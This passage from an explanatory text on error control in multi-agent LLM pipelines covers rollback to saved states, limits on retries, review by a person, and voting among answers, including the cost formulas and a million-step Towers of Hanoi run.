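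A program that copies one value from a filing should rarely cause damage, but a model that rewrites whole messages is riskier, as the inspector in the GUARDIAN experiments showed. Even a correct repair has no effect if the next agent ignores it, which happened with about a third of the corrections in Singh and Pawar's test.

### Rolling back later work

Once the Analyst and the Writer have used a wrong figure, replacing the Researcher's message is not enough. The system has to return to a saved state from before the error and repeat the work from there. (The rollback in the guard by Xie, Zhu and colleagues only returns a message to its sender.)

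Frequent checks cost more but leave less work to repeat. Zhao and colleagues consider a job of *n* steps with a check after every *k* steps. Each step goes wrong with probability *ε*, and a check costs *c* times as much as a step. If the check never errs and a failed check sends the system back to the last saved state, the expected cost is

*T*(*k*) = (*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *c*) × (1 − *ε*)⁻ᵏ

The job has *n*/*k* segments. Each attempt at a segment takes *k* + *c* units of work, and each segment needs (1 − *ε*)⁻ᵏ attempts on average. When *ε* is small and each check takes fairly little work, the best interval *k* is roughly √(*c*/*ε*).

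They tested the formula on 16-step arithmetic problems with GPT-6 Astra, which made an error in about 4.9% of steps. When a check took as much work as one step, the formula predicted that each problem would take the work of 33.6 steps if every step was checked, 24.4 if the check came every four steps, and 37.9 if it came only at the end. The measured figure for checking every four steps was 24.2. However, a program with the exact answers did the checking, and a guard that made false rejections would also discard sound steps.

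Rollback needs a limit for the whole run. When the Reviewer can send work back to the Researcher, each return gives the agents a new set of attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that two agents can send work back to each other forever if every agent has its own limit on returns. A single limit of *R* returns for the whole run prevents this, and the maximum number of attempts is *R* + 1 times what it would be without returns. Four agents with three attempts each can make at most 12 attempts without returns and 36 with two returns.

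### Holding or stopping

When a sender reaches its retry limit, the software has to hold the message for a person to review or stop the run. Review suits repeated false rejections, because a person can pass the message and correct the guard. If different senders keep reaching their limits at the same guard, the guard is probably at fault.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also give a run different final states depending on why it ended. It halts if the sender used all its attempts without success, and it ends in error if the guard couldn't judge the work. In the second case, the sender has nothing to fix and shouldn't receive another request. The task itself can also be wrong. In the *GRADUS* example, a mismatch caused by the task's initial setup remained after the agent had corrected its behaviour.

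### Voting instead of rejecting

A system can also ask for several answers from the start and choose among them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

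Each call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, covered a single move. The prompt gave the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and the model returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

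If the model is right with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the chance that the correct answer wins by *k* votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 99.9%, a lead of one vote gives an error in about one move in a thousand, which leaves practically no chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of two gives an error in about one move in a million and a 35% chance of an error-free finish, and a lead of three gives about one in a billion and a 99.9% chance. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. However, a lead of three takes at least three model calls per move, compared with about 1.07 calls, plus the guard's checks, for the fresh retries above.

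The system discarded badly formatted answers because bad formatting was a sign that the content might be wrong too. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. When a program repaired the formatting instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. Discarding the suspicious answers removed some of these shared errors. A false rejection required only one more short model call, so the filter could be strict.

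The steps have to be very small because only answers that match exactly count as votes for the same thing. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, an answer covering 100 moves is entirely correct 37% of the time, and one covering 1,000 moves only 0.004% of the time. Almost every long answer would be different, so none would build up a lead. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per answer.

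*DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five answers added only 2.0 percentage points on MBPP, a set of Python tasks, and 0.5 points on a test of function calls, because correct programs can be written in many different ways. Voting lowers accuracy when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a majority vote among five answers is right only 32% of the time.

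Independence between attempts matters just as much. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. They suggest rewording the prompt between attempts when ordinary resampling isn't enough. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when errors have a common cause, a majority vote keeps some chance of error however many agents vote. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), common causes include shared training, similar prompts and the agents' influence on each other.

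The Boeing cost figure could suit this method because it is a single value that different agents would write almost identically. But each agent would have to extract the figure from the filing separately, preferably with different software, and answer without seeing the others' results. The Writer's explanation about supply chains is a poor candidate because three correct explanations would probably use different words.
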